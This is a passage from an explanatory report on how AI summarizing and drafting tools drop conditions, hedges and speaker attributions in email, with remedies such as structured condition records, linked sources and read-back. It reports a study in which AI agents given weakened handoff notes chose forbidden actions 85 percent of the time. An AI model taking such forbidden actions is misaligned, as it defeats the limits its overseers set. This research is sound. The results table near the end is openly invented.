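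Most emails need this protection less, because they are much shorter than the conversations tested, which were around 100,000 tokens long. At 10,000 tokens, the better summarizers kept about 90 percent of the conditions in one of the settings. Losses were also smaller in real use. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 user requirements from 44 coding sessions and found that summaries preserved 81 percent. The summaries dropped about 6 percent of requests for features, but 36 percent of instructions about how to work and 37 percent of statements about what to leave alone. In an email, the equivalent of such an instruction is a line like "don't tell the client yet", which deserves a place on the list more than the main request does.

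#### Conditions that lose their force

A condition can survive in words and still stop working. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, give the example of a document that nobody may send without security approval. The handoff note mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality, and the next AI agent tries to send the document. To prevent this, they describe each condition in four fields. For the earlier email to Tom about invoices, the record might be:

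| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Status | Do not pay the second invoice yet |
| What has to happen first | Approval of the first invoice |
| Who decides | The auditors |
| What to do until then | Hold the second invoice |

The researchers gave each of 64 weakened handoff notes to two executing agents. The agents chose a forbidden action 85 percent of the time when the notes were unchanged and never when all four fields were restored. They chose one 7 percent of the time when only the status field was missing, and never when only one of the other three was missing, so an explicit "do not" appears to matter most. However, the setup favored that field because the agents were told to treat explicit blocks as binding and mere caveats as optional. A person might respond to a caveat more sensibly.

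For email, any such record would need the sender's and recipient's software to support the same format. The sender would also have to check the record for mistakes.

### Keeping hedges and names in the summary

The easiest change for the recipient is to tell the summarizing AI to keep hedges. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested such an instruction on 1,200 clinical documents, in which "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" can lead to different treatment. Three models summarized the documents with a plain prompt, then with one that told them to add nothing and not turn uncertain statements into definite ones.

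With the plain prompt, the summaries gave the right level of certainty for 43 to 46 percent of the findings they mentioned. The instruction raised this to between 56 and 63 percent. It also cut the share of findings that lost their qualifying words and became definite claims from around 40 percent to between 24 and 29 percent. When the models rewrote the documents for patients, the instruction helped less, and none got above 48 percent.

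These figures cover more than hedges, since over a third of the marked phrases were denials such as "no evidence of". Two of the researchers checked the software's work and found that it had extracted 82 percent of the phrases and findings correctly. When the researchers asked one of the models directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the right level out of five 78 percent of the time. It could usually recognize a hedge but often didn't keep it when writing a summary, which may be why a prompt isn't enough. Like the decision-aware prompt in the financial study, this instruction takes almost no effort to add and solves part of the problem.

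*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that 11 of the 19 summary sentences found to contradict the article attributed something to the wrong person or group. Those 19 sentences made up only 2.2 percent of a hand-checked sample. The misattributions often happened when the AI merged two speakers, so that "A said X" and "B said Y" became "A and B said X and Y". A summarizer could avoid this by giving each speaker a separate clause, though the summary would be longer and the study did not test this remedy.

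### Linking each line to the original

Links from a summary to its source let a reader check the summary without rereading the whole message. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) describes an interface in which pointing at a phrase in the summary highlights the matching passage in the source. The reader can also hold down a key to highlight every source passage that the summary covers. Any text left unhighlighted is missing from the summary, so links can expose omissions as well as errors.

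Twenty people answered questions about medical notes with and without the links. When the summary contained an AI error, correct answers rose from 12.5 percent without the links to 70 percent with them. When experts had verified the summary, correct answers rose from 75 to 90 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Participants also answered faster with the links. Experts judged 129 of the 159 links completely correct. Experts needed 10 to 25 minutes to verify a summary of about 150 words and its links, which is too long for email.

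The questions were deliberately tricky, and participants had a reason to consult the source. But Priya would have no question to answer, only a short, plausible summary. *VArify* (2026) states that "Evidence availability does not ensure scrutiny." It cites research in which even experts put too much trust in wrong AI answers that came with a helpful-looking diagram. Outlook's numbered links could have the same effect if people take their presence as proof.

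An interface can also show the omissions without requiring a click. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) proposes a list of the key facts in a witness's testimony that marks which ones the summaries leave out. For a short email, though, such a list could easily be longer than the message itself.

### Showing what is uncertain

A summary can be uncertain because the sender was unsure or because the AI may have misread the email, and the display should show which. For example, "Review probably moving to Thursday" conveys the sender's doubt, while a warning that the summary may be wrong refers to a possible error by the AI.

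Charts can preserve the sender's doubt without words. *UncertaintyVis* (2026) turns documents into charts that show how tentative each claim is. Readers matched charts to the right text 85 percent of the time and texts to the right chart 76 percent of the time. In an email preview, keeping "probably" takes less space than any symbol. *Trustworthy Summarization via Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) deals with the software's uncertainty by attaching a confidence estimate to each summary. This could help if low confidence coincided with real errors, but a model could assign high confidence to the Wednesday deadline because it appeared in the email.

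### Asking the recipient to say it back

Unlike the safeguards so far, read-back doesn't depend on someone knowing where to look, because the recipient states what they understood and the sender compares it with what they meant. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* describes a medical version, in which the clinician explains something, asks the patient to repeat what they understood, clarifies any mistakes, and checks again as often as necessary. The clinician may begin by saying that the purpose is to check how well the two are communicating, which makes the exchange feel less like an exam.

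*Teach-back*, a systematic review, found that 95 percent of studies reported that the method was effective. The studies were of moderate quality, and most measured learning immediately afterward. They also concern patients hearing unfamiliar information in person, so they are only indirect evidence that the method works for colleagues who exchange emails.

People often skip confirming a message even when the stakes are high. In *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products*, teams treating badly injured patients used closed-loop communication, in which the receiver confirms an order aloud, for 111 of 151 medication orders and 13 of 21 blood orders. The study was prompted by an incomplete spoken order that led to a patient receiving the wrong type of blood. Written messages may need confirmation less than spoken ones do. An analysis of surgical claims cited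 by *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery* traced about 85 percent of the harm from communication failures to spoken exchanges and 4 percent to written ones, but surgical teams also communicate mostly by talking.

In email, a read-back could be one sentence: "So the review is definitely on Thursday, and you need the slides by Wednesday?" It adds an extra message each way, so people could reasonably save it for money, firm dates and conditions. The read-back shows what Priya understood only if she writes it herself, from memory.

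### Testing a pair of tools

An office that wants to know how its own tools behave can run a small test:

1. Collect real notes of several kinds, and list the content units in each before running anything.
2. Have the drafting tool expand each note and the summarizing tool condense the result. Repeat this at least ten times with the normal settings.
3. Mark each unit in each summary as kept, changed or lost, and record anything invented.
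4. Mark the drafts in the same way, to find out which step caused each error.
5. Have the summarizing tool condense the original notes too, and compare both results with simply sending the note.

The list has to come first because missing content is easy to overlook, especially for AI checkers. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models spotted omissions substantially better when placeholders marked the missing text, and a list of units gives the checker similar cues. Fox and colleagues got their best results by having a model list the facts in a medical consultation and then look for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of their two methods flagged only 37 percent of the notes with an omission, and it also flagged 6 percent of the complete ones. So a person should do the marking, or at least check it.

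Here are invented results for ten runs with the note to Priya:

| Unit in the note | Kept | Changed | Lost | Kept when the AI summarized the note directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The review moves to Thursday | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| The move is unconfirmed | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Slides needed before the review | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Cost slides matter most | 2 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| **Total out of 40** | **25** | **3** | **12** | **37** |

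Six of the ten summaries also contained an invented deadline, compared with none when the AI summarized the note. Sending the note unchanged would deliver all 40 units with no invented details.

The individual rows are more useful than the total of 25. They show that these tools reliably convey the day but not whether it is settled, and this combination misled Priya. If all ten drafts included "unconfirmed" and seven contained a deadline, the summarizing tool needs an instruction to keep hedges, and the drafting tool needs a change to address the deadlines.

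Ten runs can reveal a common error but can't rule out a rare one. A tool that loses a unit in 10 percent of runs has about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of keeping it in all ten. With 30 runs, that chance falls to about 4 percent. Lower temperatures and stricter prompts may reduce the variation, as they did in the translation chains, but most email users can't change either.

Marking the texts also doesn't cover the last stage, what the recipient understands. To check this, the office can show each version to colleagues who haven't seen the others and ask what they would do next. If those who read only the two-line note can't tell which review it means, sending the note has a drawback that the table doesn't show.
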